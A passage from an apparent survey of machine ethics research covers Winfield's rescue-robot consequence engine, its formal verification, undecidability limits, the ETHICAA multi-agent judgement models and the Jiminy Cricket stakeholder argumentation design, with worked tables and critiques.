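Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory took a governor out of simulation and put it on physical robots. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a "consequence engine", which simulates each action open to the robot and scores the danger to everyone nearby. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a hole. Suppose a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options:

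| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous to the person. In this case it moves ahead and right, risking a collision. A governor that could only veto harmful actions would probably have left the robot standing still while the person fell.

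Winfield and colleagues tested the design on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the consequence engine, and other e-pucks, which could not detect the hole, stood in for humans. Every half second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. The simulations ran on a laptop, and an external tracking system supplied the robots' positions.

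On its own, robot A avoided the hole every time. When one "human" headed for the hole, A intercepted it and turned it away in every run. When two did, A rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of 33 runs and both in 9 per cent. It saved neither in about 14 runs.

The failures came from indecision. When both "humans" were in equal danger, the engine favoured neither, and A could try to reach both and arrive too late for either. A's successes came largely from small differences in starting positions and times, which made the engine detect one danger before the other. A rule that made A pick one "human" and keep to that choice would probably have saved more. Winfield's blog post about the trials, *On internal models part 2* (2014), describes one failed run as "dithering" and does not claim that the robot is ethical in a formal sense.

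### Verifying the rescue robot

Trials cover only the situations that the experimenters set up. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore used model checking, in which a program checks whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a system. Bringsjord's robot would have to prove each action permissible before taking it, whereas model checking takes place before the robot is deployed. Researchers from both sides later wrote a joint paper, *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023).

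Dennis and colleagues rewrote the consequence engine and replaced the arena with a grid of five by five squares, with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole, while the robot could move in a straight line to any square. The results were mixed:

- The robot always reaches its goal.
- If the robot detects that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human does not fall in. This holds for both humans.
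- The checker could not establish that no human ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the human.
- Human 1 never falls in, but human 2 does so with a probability of 0.71875, or about 72 per cent.

The robot obeyed its ethical rule throughout. Its first move was always to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, because it could not yet detect any danger to the humans. From there the hole blocked its way to human 2. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless move will leave no good options later. The 72 per cent figure shows how little a correct proof may imply about how many people a robot saves, but it is not a forecast for the physical robots, which moved differently in a much less crude environment.

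Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot falls into the hole, or the human or the robot collides with something. The checker covered all 65,536 cases and confirmed, for example, that the engine selects an action predicted to send the human into the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. This supports the claim that the engine applies its designers' intended priorities in any surroundings, but it is not evidence that the predictions are accurate or the priorities are right.

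### What a proof guarantees

A proof applies to a formal model, and the robot may differ from the model. The original e-pucks chose actions by adding weighted scores, while the verified engine applied strict priorities, so Dennis and colleagues did not verify the software that ran in the arena. In earlier work on autonomous vehicles, Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues proved that an agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it picks the least unethical one. A vehicle with a faulty sensor could run someone over without contradicting that theorem, because the agent would not know that anyone was there. Tests can expose such a fault, so they are still needed, even though Bringsjord and colleagues make a sound case against relying on them. Dennis and colleagues themselves planned to combine verification with physical trials.

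The search for a proof may also never end. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, needs a richer logic than the hospital example does, because it covers every robot, every human and every kind of harm. Logics that can express "every" and "some" in this general way are undecidable. A suitable prover will eventually find any proof that exists, but if there is none it may search forever, and a robot waiting for a proof cannot always tell whether one exists.

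Decidable problems can also be slow to solve. If Dennis and colleagues had added a fifth outcome to their four, the number of cases would have risen from 65,536 to 1,048,576. Bringsjord and colleagues, however, estimated that with their own method a robot's code and background facts would come to at most four million formulas, which they thought provers could already handle fast enough.

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) describe a later prover for a richer logic in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*. It replaces each statement about a belief or duty with a plain symbol and then runs an ordinary prover. If that fails, it applies special rules for beliefs and duties to derive more formulas, and tries again. They had not yet proved that the method is sound (it proves only what follows) or complete (it can prove everything that follows). If a robot acts only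 on proof, an incomplete prover will make it refuse some permitted acts, and an unsound one could let it perform a forbidden act.

### A choice that no algorithm can always settle

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a case in which no prover, however good, could remove these limits. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software that controls a railway switch. She says that she has reformed and hands over the complete source code. A robot must decide whether to release her. It ought to detain her if some input would make the software send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. The code contains all the information needed to determine which choice is right.

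The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. Englert and colleagues turn this into a problem about the switch:

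1. Take any program B and its input.
2. Write switch software that receives a signal of n bits and simulates the first n steps of B.
3. If B stops within those n steps, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. If not, it sends the trolley along the safe track.
4. Some signal therefore endangers the workers if B eventually stops, and no signal does if B runs forever.

A robot that always judged such software correctly would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This is true even though the switch software itself always finishes quickly. The robot could try longer and longer signals and would eventually catch any malicious program, but it would never finish clearing a harmless one, so an innocent engineer could stay in custody forever. Englert and colleagues do not claim that a human guard would do better.

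The theorem rules out a method that is right in every case, but practical systems seldom need one. Englert and colleagues accept that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial. Designers can also restrict the logic, as with Horty's decidable logic, the simple conditions in Arkin's governor and the finite grid of Dennis and colleagues, but a restricted logic cannot express some moral distinctions. In the language used by Dennis and colleagues, for instance, an outcome is equally bad in every context, which they consider too simple for a home robot that must weigh privacy against a duty to report.

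Time limits are the other practical remedy. Winfield's engine had half a second for each round of simulations. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's layered design starts with fast, shallow checks, then compares the case with earlier ones. It uses slower, more expressive logics only if those steps don't produce a confident answer. If time runs out, the robot needs a default, such as refusing to act or calling a person.

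Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. A computer can always check a finished proof in a finite time, even when no program could be sure of finding one. In the railway case, the engineer would have to prove that her software is safe, and the robot would release her only if the proof was valid, so it would never release her because of a wrong guess about the code. But an engineer who had written harmless software and could not prove it would remain in custody. People have to decide whether that default is acceptable before the robot starts work.

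## Agents that judge each other's conduct, 2007 to 2018

Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong. In the 1790s, the writer Benjamin Constant objected with the case of a murderer who comes to a house and asks where his intended victim is hiding. Constant argued that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that a murderer has no such right. A program that follows "do not lie" as an unconditional rule cannot lie even to the murderer, as Kant's view requires.

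In 2007 the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia modelled ethical rules about lying in answer set programming, a form of logic programming that computes the consistent sets of conclusions of rules with exceptions. A simple rule of this type is:

wrong(lie) ← not exception(lie)

Here "not" means that the program cannot derive an exception, which is weaker than proving that there is none. The rule is defeasible, like the one about keeping appointments, so the program concludes that the lie is wrong until a programmer adds that the questioner is a murderer and that lies to murderers are exceptions. A computer can work out and compare the implications of Kant's theory, which has no exceptions, and Constant's, which has at least one, but it cannot determine which theory is right.

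### From one ethical agent to many

Ganascia later took part in ETHICAA, the French project behind the scheduling assistants and the diabetes monitor described earlier. Its members thought that research on machine ethics had focused too much on single agents. Most designs gave one agent ethical principles and treated all the others as part of its surroundings. This may be enough for an agent that only has to behave well itself, but one that must choose partners or decide whom to punish also needs to judge how others behave. For example, a trading program could follow the principles of responsible investment without being able to tell whether other traders do.

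The project also expected agents to differ in their ethics. Belloni and colleagues point out that agents in open systems have different designers and act for different people, whose ethics depend on culture, context and experience. They therefore wanted each agent to represent its own ethics explicitly and be able to reason about the ethics of others, rather than have one set of principles built into every agent.

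### The judgement process

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a process that an agent can use both to choose its own actions and to judge those of others. They separate a theory of the good, which classifies conduct as good or bad, from a theory of the right, which determines what is acceptable all things considered. For example, stealing may be bad, yet it may be acceptable for a starving orphan to steal an apple. The process has four stages:

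1. Awareness: the agent forms beliefs about the situation and updates its desires.
2. Evaluation: it works out which actions would satisfy a desire and which ones it is able to carry out.
3. Goodness: it uses its moral values and rules to work out which actions are moral.
4. Rightness: it applies ethical principles to the results of the earlier stages and selects the rightful action or actions.

The last two stages use four kinds of knowledge:

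- A value support links an action in a given situation to a moral value. For instance, ⟨⟨give(α), belief(poor(α))⟩, generosity⟩ means that giving to agent α supports generosity if the giver believes that α is poor.
- A moral rule attaches a moral rating to an action or a value in a given situation, as in "being honest with a liar is quite good".
- An ethical principle is a function that returns "true" or "false" for each action, depending on what the agent can do, what it wants and what it considers moral.
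- A preference order ranks the principles.

Because these parts are separate, a hospital could replace an agent's moral rules with a code of medical ethics and leave its principles alone.

### Tell, lie or refuse

Cointe and colleagues apply the process to Constant's case. Agent B is hiding agent A from agent C, who wants to kill A and threatens to kill B too if B does not cooperate. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B wants to avoid trouble with C. B has three principles:

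- Motivation: do an action if it is possible and at least one moral rule or desire supports it.
- Prohibition: avoid an action if at least one moral rule forbids it.
- Double effect: the action must satisfy the doctrine of double effect.

| Action | Motivation | Prohibition | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | True | False | True |
| Lie | True | False | False |
| Refuse to answer | True | True | True |

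B ranks double effect first, prohibition second and motivation last. Double effect rules out lying, and prohibition then rules out telling the truth, so B refuses to answer. This result depends on a tie-breaking rule that lets B apply the next principle when its top-ranked one allows several actions. Without that rule, telling the truth and refusing are equally right and B faces a dilemma, which Cointe and colleagues define as a choice that an ethical principle cannot settle.

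Refusing satisfies all three principles, so with the tie-breaking rule B refuses however they are ranked. Lying never does better than telling the truth. If C treated silence as an answer, so that B could only lie or tell the truth, and the other entries stayed the same, B would betray A under every ranking. Constant devised the case to show that this is the wrong answer. The fault is in the entries, which count neither the life that a lie would save nor C's threat to kill B for refusing.

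### Deriving the verdicts

Cointe and colleagues give the entries in the table without deriving them. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, wanted a program to derive such verdicts itself. They criticise an earlier system that prohibited intentional killing but needed its programmer to state, for each action, whether it counted as intentional killing. Their own framework, also written in answer set programming, has four linked models:

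- The action model works out which events happen and what is true at each moment.
- The causal model traces which events lead to which others.
- The model of the Good rates events as good or bad, for example by whether they violate someone's rights.
- The model of the Right decides which actions are permissible.

The first two models contain no ethics. In Constant's case, they could produce this chain:

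1. B tells C where A is hiding.
2. C therefore knows where A is.
3. This was the last condition needed for the killing, so C kills A.

Under the model of the Good, the killing is bad because it violates A's right to life. If the model of the Right is based on consequences, it can forbid B to tell the truth. If it consists only of duties, it can forbid B to lie, regardless of the model of the Good. A designer can replace one model, keep the other three and see what difference the change makes.

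Berreby and colleagues hoped to move moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They partly succeeded, since the program works out the causal chain, but someone still has to specify which events violate which rights. Under one of their rules, any event that involves people and does not violate a given right counts as good with respect to that right. Oddly, this makes reading a weather forecast to an audience good with respect to the right to life. Their alternative theory, based on values, avoids this because it allows events to be neutral.

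### Judging Little John

An agent judges another by running the process of Cointe and colleagues and checking whether the other's action is among the results. The judging agent can use its own beliefs and ethics throughout or replace some of them with the other agent's.

| Kind of judgement | What the judge takes from the other agent | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Only the observed action | Whether the judge would consider the action right in its own position |
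| Partly informed | Beliefs, desires and available actions | Whether the action was right given what the agent believed |
| Partly informed | Moral values and rules | Whether, for example, a physician followed a medical code |
| Partly informed | Principles and their ranking | Whether the two theories of the right recommend the same action |
| Fully informed | All of these | Whether the agent followed its own ethics |

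Cointe and colleagues demonstrated this with a program about Robin Hood, in which agents can give, steal, tax, court someone or wait. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor agent. He wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich, and he considers generosity to the poor moral. His preferred principle requires an action that is possible, moral and desired, but no action is all three. His next choice is an action that is possible, moral and not undesired. Only giving to Paul qualifies, so he should do that. If he had ranked desire above duty, courting Marian, stealing from Prince John and stealing from Peter would have tied.

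Robin then learns that Little John has given money to Peter:

1. In a blind judgement, Robin compares this gift with his own rightful action, giving to Paul. They differ, so he judges Little John unethical.
2. In a partly informed judgement, Robin uses Little John's beliefs, according to which Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Giving to Peter is now the rightful action, so Robin judges Little John ethical.
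3. In a fully informed judgement, Robin also takes over Little John's desires, rules and principles, and can reproduce his whole decision.

The change of verdict is reasonable, since Little John was generous and at worst mistaken about who was poor. But the blind test is far too strict. Robin has only one rightful action, so he would also condemn an agent that waited. The informed test may be too lenient, because it relies on Little John's beliefs whether or not he took any care to check them. A fully informed judgement is also limited as a moral test, because an agent with cruel rules passes if it follows them consistently.

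### Ethical traders

The group next tried the process in a simulated stock market. In the experiment by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, there were three kinds of trader:

- Ten agents for each asset placed random orders, to imitate the noise of a real market.
- Eight agents followed a simple strategy with no ethics. They bought when the average price over the past 20 minutes was above the average over 40 minutes, and otherwise sold. They did the opposite when the price moved unusually far from its average.
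- Two ethical agents used the same strategy to decide which trades they wanted, but then applied moral rules about the environment.

Each agent began with a random portfolio worth about 500 euros. The ethical agents considered it moral to trade shares in Legrand, a maker of electrical equipment, because it had an environmental label. They rated trading in the energy company EDF as both moral and immoral, because nuclear power helps against climate change but does not promote renewable energy. They preferred trades that were possible, desired, moral and not immoral. If no trade met all four conditions, they could make a desired trade that was not immoral.

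The ethical agents traded Legrand most often and turned to other shares when no moral trade was available. The number of EDF shares in the portfolio that Cointe and colleagues examined never changed. They present this as expected, since none of the agent's principles allowed an immoral trade. But this also kept the agent from selling the EDF shares it already had. An investor who objected to nuclear power would probably want to sell them, so the moral rule should have treated buying and selling differently.

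The experiment shows that a few explicit rules can change what a trader does. Cointe and colleagues say it cannot show how much such ethics would cost an investor with a realistic strategy, or how a population of ethical agents would affect a market. The agents judged only their own actions.

### From judgements to trust

Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, the fifth report of the ETHICAA project, added judgements of others. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* presents the same approach, in which an agent decides whom to cooperate with by keeping a record of how others behave:

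1. The judge observes an action and checks whether it conforms to the judge's own ethics.
2. It calculates a score for the other agent, which is the total weight of the conforming actions divided by the total weight of all the actions judged.
3. It converts the score into an "image". In the market experiment, a score below 0.4 was improper, one from 0.4 up to 0.6 was neutral, and a higher one was congruent.
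4. If the image is good enough, the judge trusts the agent.

A judge can forgive past conduct by giving recent actions more weight. Suppose an agent makes four bad trades and then four good ones. If all eight count equally, its score is 0.5 and its image is neutral. If the last four count double, its score is 8/12, or about 0.67, and its image is congruent. A judge can also be tolerant by setting a low threshold until it has seen enough actions.

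Trust can be general or limited to certain moral rules, such as those about honesty. It can also become part of an agent's ethics. For example, an agent may have a rule that it is irresponsible to delegate work to agents known to be unethical. Since judging is itself an action, an agent may also consider it immoral to judge others on too little evidence.

To test the model, Boissier and colleagues created three groups of ethical traders with different theories of the good, along with traders that placed random orders. One ethical trader judged all the others. Traders that shared its ethics kept similar scores, while the scores of most others moved slowly towards a level that depended on their behaviour. Some random traders stayed at exactly 0 or 1, because each dealt in a single asset and the judge either always or never approved of trading it.

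A trader that places random orders in an approved share thus earns a perfect score. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the model measures only whether behaviour conforms to an ethics and does not consider intentions. It also cannot determine why an action failed to conform, which may be because the two agents have different values, principles or beliefs about the facts. Boissier and colleagues report how the scores developed, but not whether agents that used them cooperated better or avoided bad partners. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) combined ethical judgement with agents that learn.

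### The patient who eats sweets

In the project's fourth report, also called *Ethics and autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) return to the diabetes monitor, which they call the benevolent monitoring agent. They use two models for a case in which a patient eats sweets and does not want the physician to know.

The first model is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move as events happen. Each value has a token, and a decision that violates the value removes its token.

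| Monitor's decision | Protect the patient's health | Respect the patient's autonomy | Do not lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Betrayed | Kept | Betrayed |
| Warn only the patient | Kept | Betrayed | Betrayed |
| Tell only the physician | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Telling only the physician appears to be the perfect choice. But in the model, keeping a secret from the physician counts as a lie, while keeping one from the patient does not. The model also stops before the physician reacts, so it leaves out any loss of autonomy if the physician then orders the patient to stop eating sweets. Boissier and colleagues note both points and ask whether the duty not to lie should also protect the patient.

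The second model is an argumentation framework, a graph of arguments and the attacks between them. The program searches for stable sets of arguments, whose members do not defeat each other but together defeat every argument outside the set. The monitor can inform the physician, promise the patient to keep the secret, do both, or do neither. Its values are honesty and, as long as the patient's health is not in danger, privacy.

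When the patient has eaten a sweet, there is one stable set, in which the monitor informs the physician and makes no promise. It can explain that it was designed to inform the physician and that it puts honesty before privacy. When the patient has eaten nothing and still asks for secrecy, there are three stable sets. The monitor can make the promise and keep quiet, inform the physician without making the promise, or do neither. No stable set allows it to make the promise and break it, but the program does not choose among the three remaining options.

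The designers settled much of this in advance. For simplicity, they treated a single sweet as a danger to health, and they decided that privacy loses its importance when health is in danger. The two models are also inconsistent, because telling the physician betrays no value in the Petri net but betrays the patient's privacy in the argumentation framework.

### When the judges disagree

Every verdict in these systems depends on the judge's beliefs, rules and principles, and Cointe and colleagues build this into their definition of judgement. An earlier ETHICAA report, *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* by Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2015), argues that people who disagree about a principle such as equal rights usually share the underlying values but differ over which has priority in a particular situation. If so, agents could share a list of values and each rank them differently.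 This would help them understand each other's verdicts, but they would still need a way to choose between the rankings.

An informed judgement also requires private information. In the calendar example, Anna's assistant can judge fairly whether Ben's was right to refuse to give a reason only if it knows about the hospital appointment, which Ben wants to hide. An agent accused of wrongdoing might also lie about what it believed. Cointe and colleagues do not model how agents share such information. Boissier and colleagues suggest that agents could infer each other's ethics from behaviour, but they recognise the limits of this. If Friar Tuck never steals from the poor, Little John cannot tell whether Tuck objects to all stealing or only to stealing from the poor.

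Even complete information may not end a dispute. Suppose Anna's assistant puts openness first and Ben's puts privacy first. Each may judge the other unethical by its own standards. If they exchange all their beliefs and principles, each may find that the other has followed its own ethics, but they still will not agree on whether Ben's assistant must give a reason. The 2017 report rates the judgement process as the most complete of the project's models but notes that it does not represent authority, so nothing in it determines whose verdict counts.

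The project's main answer is a collective ethics, a set of rules and principles for a whole group. A group could write these rules and principles down, derive them by merging its members' ethics, or let them emerge from behaviour. In the 2018 report's example, Robin Hood and Little John form the Merry Men, while the Sheriff of Nottingham recruits soldiers who consider all stealing immoral. If Friar Tuck joins the Merry Men, he could make an exception to his own rule against stealing, or take part only in actions that satisfy both his ethics and the group's, such as giving to the poor. The report does not settle which he should do, or how groups should merge their members' ethics or enforce the result.

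Agents that cannot agree could also form separate groups. Boissier and colleagues study this with hedonic games, mathematical models in which each agent ranks the groups it could belong to. In their version, agents may have different standards for accepting a division into groups. One agent may accept any division that leaves it no worse off than it would be alone, while another may accept a division only if no group it prefers would take it in. A division is stable if it meets every agent's standard.

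A division into groups can be stable even when every agent would prefer a different one. In one of their examples with three agents, the first two form a pair and the third is alone, though all three would prefer to be in one group. The third agent's standard is satisfied as long as it is no worse off than alone, and the other two consider only moves that a single agent can make, so no agent moves and the division remains stable.

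## Combining the norms of several stakeholders, 2018 to 2026

Several parties may have a claim on how a single machine behaves, and the machine cannot split into separate groups as disagreeing agents can. A smart home, for example, serves the family living in it, represents its manufacturer and has to operate within the law. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, first released in 2018, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) asked how such a machine could combine the values of all its stakeholders.

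Liao and colleagues named their design after Jiminy Cricket, who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a program that supplies norms and arguments on its behalf, because the machine can't consult the family, the company and a government official before every decision. Together the avatars form a "moral council". If they all agree that an available action is ethical, the machine takes it. Otherwise, the council works out a recommendation. Liao and colleagues wanted the outcome of a disagreement to depend on the stakeholders' reasons, whatever ethical theory each one follows, rather than on a majority vote or a fixed rule that the law always comes first.

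### Arguments and attacks

The council uses an argumentation framework, the kind of graph that the ETHICAA project used for its diabetes monitor. Phan Minh Dung set out the theory in 1995. A framework is a pair (𝒜, R), where 𝒜 is a set of arguments and R specifies which arguments attack which. The theory then defines which arguments a reasonable person could accept together:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member.
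- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.

An argument can attack another in three ways. It can *rebut* the other's conclusion, *undercut* the inference that leads to that conclusion, or *undermine* the other argument by contradicting one of its assumptions. The first two are Pollock's, described earlier.

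### A teenager smokes marijuana

In the main example, a house with internal cameras and air-quality sensors detects marijuana in a teenager's room. Possession is illegal there. The house can do nothing, alert only the adults, or alert the police as well. Liao and colleagues construct five arguments, and attach values to those that rely on norms:

- **A, from the parents:** Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour (health), and parents should be alerted to bad behaviour (responsibility). Once they know, the house should not alert the police (autonomy).
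- **B, from the law:** A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally (health and legality), and the house should alert the police to illegal behaviour (legality).
- **C, from the manufacturer:** The company should do good to its customers (customers' good), so the house should not report them to the police unless the law requires it (privacy).
- **D, from the teenager:** The marijuana is for a medical purpose, so smoking it does not count as illegal.
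- **E, from background knowledge:** An observation indicates that the purpose is recreational.

A and B rebut each other, and so do B and C. D undercuts B, because it accepts that the teenager is smoking but denies that this amounts to illegal behaviour. E undermines D by contradicting the assumption about medical use. The preferred extensions follow in four steps:

1. Nothing attacks E, so every preferred extension contains it.
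2. E attacks D, and nothing can defend D by attacking E, so no preferred extension contains D.
3. If a set contains B, it cannot contain A or C. B attacks both of them in return, so {B, E} is a preferred extension.
4. If a set leaves out B, it can contain both A and C, which do not conflict. They attack B in return, so {A, C, E} is also a preferred extension.

The arguments alone therefore support two positions, one for calling the police and one against. The grounded extension, a more cautious standard, contains only E, which does not settle whether the house should call the police.

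If the house had no evidence of recreational use, nothing would attack D. D would then eliminate B, and the only preferred extension would be {A, C, D}. The house would not call the police, and nobody would need to rank values.

### Comparing the values

To choose between {B, E} and {A, C, E}, Liao and colleagues assume an order of values, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good and health. The case for calling the police promotes legality and health, while the case against promotes all of them except legality.

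An order of single values does not yet determine which *set* of values is better. Liao and colleagues consider two rules for comparing sets V₁ and V₂:

- Under the democratic rule, V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if, for every value in V₂, V₁ contains a value that ranks at least as high.
- Under the elitist rule, V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if V₂ contains some value that no value in V₁ ranks below.

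The names are misleading when all the values are ranked in a single order, because the democratic rule then compares the highest value in each set and the elitist rule compares the lowest. Legality ranks above every value in the other set, so the democratic rule selects {B, E} and the house calls the police. The lowest value in both sets is health, so the elitist rule leaves a tie.

Small changes to the order can reverse the decision. Liao and colleagues use the first order in the table below, and the others are invented variations on it.

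| Order of values | Democratic rule | Elitist rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | Call the police | Tie |
| Privacy moved to the top | Do not call | Tie |
| Health moved to the top | Tie | Call the police |
| Legality moved to the bottom | Do not call | Do not call |

The arguments, evidence and stakeholders are the same in every row. Whoever supplies the order and the comparison rule therefore decides this case, and the council supplies neither. Under the democratic rule, it also makes no difference that the case against calling promotes five values and the case for calling promotes only two.

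Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply the order when they approve a system for sale, although users might set it for systems that cannot do much harm. They leave open how to choose it, but suggest that the stakeholders may need another layer of argument about the values themselves. They also worry that a user who writes norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage. To address this, they look to social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, where Arrow's theorem limits what any method of merging rankings can achieve.

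### Three stages instead of a value order

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, dropped the fixed order of values because the stakeholders may not agree on one. The later design first checks whether the stakeholders' separate recommendations conflict. If they do, it tries up to three remedies:

1. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph, where they can attack each other.
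2. It merges the norms themselves, so that a single argument can use norms from different stakeholders.
3. It ranks the stakeholders, using rules that depend on the situation.

It can stop as soon as the remaining extensions contain no conflicting duties. Merging can help because some norms only classify facts. Under such a norm, one thing *counts as* another, and another stakeholder's duty may then apply to the result.

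The example is a smart speaker, made by a company registered in Norway, that records its users and picks up information about a grave danger to society. The stakeholders supply these norms:

- **Law:** The speaker should comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
- **User:** A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device with information about a grave danger should report it.
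- **Manufacturer:** A speaker that detects such a danger should collect data without the users' permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

Under the law's norms alone, the recommendation is to comply with the law; under the user's, to protect privacy; and under the manufacturer's, to collect data without permission. These recommendations conflict, so the program goes through the three stages.

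| Stage | Recommendations still possible |
|---|---|
| Arguments combined | Collect data and report the danger; *or* protect privacy |
| Norms merged | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger; *or* collect data and report the danger; *or* comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
| Stakeholders ranked | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger |

Merging the norms makes the disagreement worse, raising the number of possible recommendations from two to three. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about the GDPR together produce an argument that neither stakeholder's norms could produce alone. In a variant of the example, the law has no norm about the GDPR and permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. Permissions take priority over duties in this system, so merging the norms leaves only one recommendation, to comply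 with the law and report the danger.

In the original example, the ranking rules resolve the conflict. The law takes priority over the manufacturer whenever the device collects data. The law also takes priority over the user if the device has found a danger; otherwise, the user takes priority over the law. The duty to report the danger still comes from the user. Once the law's argument has defeated the user's argument for privacy, no remaining argument defeats the user's argument for reporting.

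The final recommendation is strange because the speaker complies with a data protection regulation but gives up protecting privacy. It does so because Liao and colleagues entered "comply with the law" and "protect privacy" as incompatible. The program can only work with the conflicts its designers describe, and a mistake in describing them affects every later stage.

The ranking also depends on whether the speaker has found a danger. If it had found none, the same rules would have required it to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR. A false alarm would therefore be enough to make it report its user. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute what counts as a threat, but for brevity they treat the danger in the example as a fact.

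### What the council leaves open

The ranking rules come from outside, like the value order in the first version. Liao and colleagues take the rules as given and say only that their source depends on the field of use. The rules are more flexible than a single ranking, since the user can take priority in one situation and the law in another, but whoever writes them still decides the hardest cases.

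A conflict may also remain after all three stages. The program could then leave the agent free to choose, or pass on the duties from a largest possible group of extensions that contains no conflict. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, observe that when priorities fail to resolve a conflict between norms, the usual procedure is to ask a person. Asking a person seems the better default for a smart home, where a call to the police can usually wait a few minutes, but it would not suit a self-driving car. The number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially from one stage to the next, so for urgent decisions Liao and colleagues propose that the program work through the stages until a deadline and then use its best recommendation so far.

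The design can act as a governor for an agent with no ethics of its own, or as an adviser to one that reasons about ethics itself. It handles only situations that the stakeholders identified in advance, which raises the question of why designers should not settle them before selling the device. In the extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues answer that stakeholders change during a device's lifetime, and that separate avatars make it possible to add or remove one and to trace who supported which decision. This is a good reason to keep the norms separate, but it does not require the device to resolve the conflicts itself. They also concede that the shortcomings of any such method are still difficult to evaluate. They support the design only with proofs and worked examples, although Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, has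 since built on it to supervise agents that learn.

### Reading an explanation off the graph

Liao and colleagues chose argumentation partly because the graph can supply an explanation. They think a formal proof may satisfy a regulator but does not explain a decision to ordinary people. If the parents ask why the house called the police, the program can trace the answer as follows:

1. The conclusion comes from argument B, which relies on an observation (a child is smoking marijuana) and two norms (this counts as illegal, and the house should alert the police to illegal behaviour).
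2. The program selected {B, E} because it is the better set under the democratic rule.
3. It rejected A and C because B attacks them, and D because E attacks it.

The program can also explain why it did not do something else, by finding the argument for the alternative and showing what defeated it. This is useful because people who ask for an explanation often want to know why one thing happened rather than another.

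"The house rejected A because it accepted B" is true, but it doesn't explain why the house preferred B. If the house had chosen {A, C, E}, it would have been equally true that it rejected B because it accepted A. Only step 2 explains the choice between A and B, and it relies on the order of values. A parent can't learn from the graph why legality comes before responsibility.

The smart speaker can give a somewhat better explanation, because its ranking rules include the conditions under which they apply. It can tell the user that it did not protect privacy because it had detected a danger, and that in such cases the law takes priority over the user. The user can then dispute whether there was a danger or whether the law should take priority in such cases.

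### Adding up violations

A different approach is to accept that the machine will break some norm and to make the violation as small as possible. Engesser and Ciabattoni proposed such a method in October 2026 in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*. "Doxastic" means concerned with belief, and the logic covers both what an agent ought to do and what it believes.

Conflicting duties do not make this logic explode, as they do standard deontic logic. An action can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, and the language has no way to merge two duties into a single duty to do both. Each norm n has a weight v(n), which is a positive whole number. If an agent makes decision d in situation s, its cost is:

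cost(d, s) = the sum of v(n) for every norm n that the agent violates

The agent may not know which situation it is in, so it finds the highest cost each decision could have, given what it believes, and chooses the decision for which that cost is lowest.

In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, an emergency vehicle is approaching a self-driving car from behind. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right. Another, with weight 2, forbids this if there is a cyclist on the right. The car does not know whether there is one.

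| Decision | No cyclist | Cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

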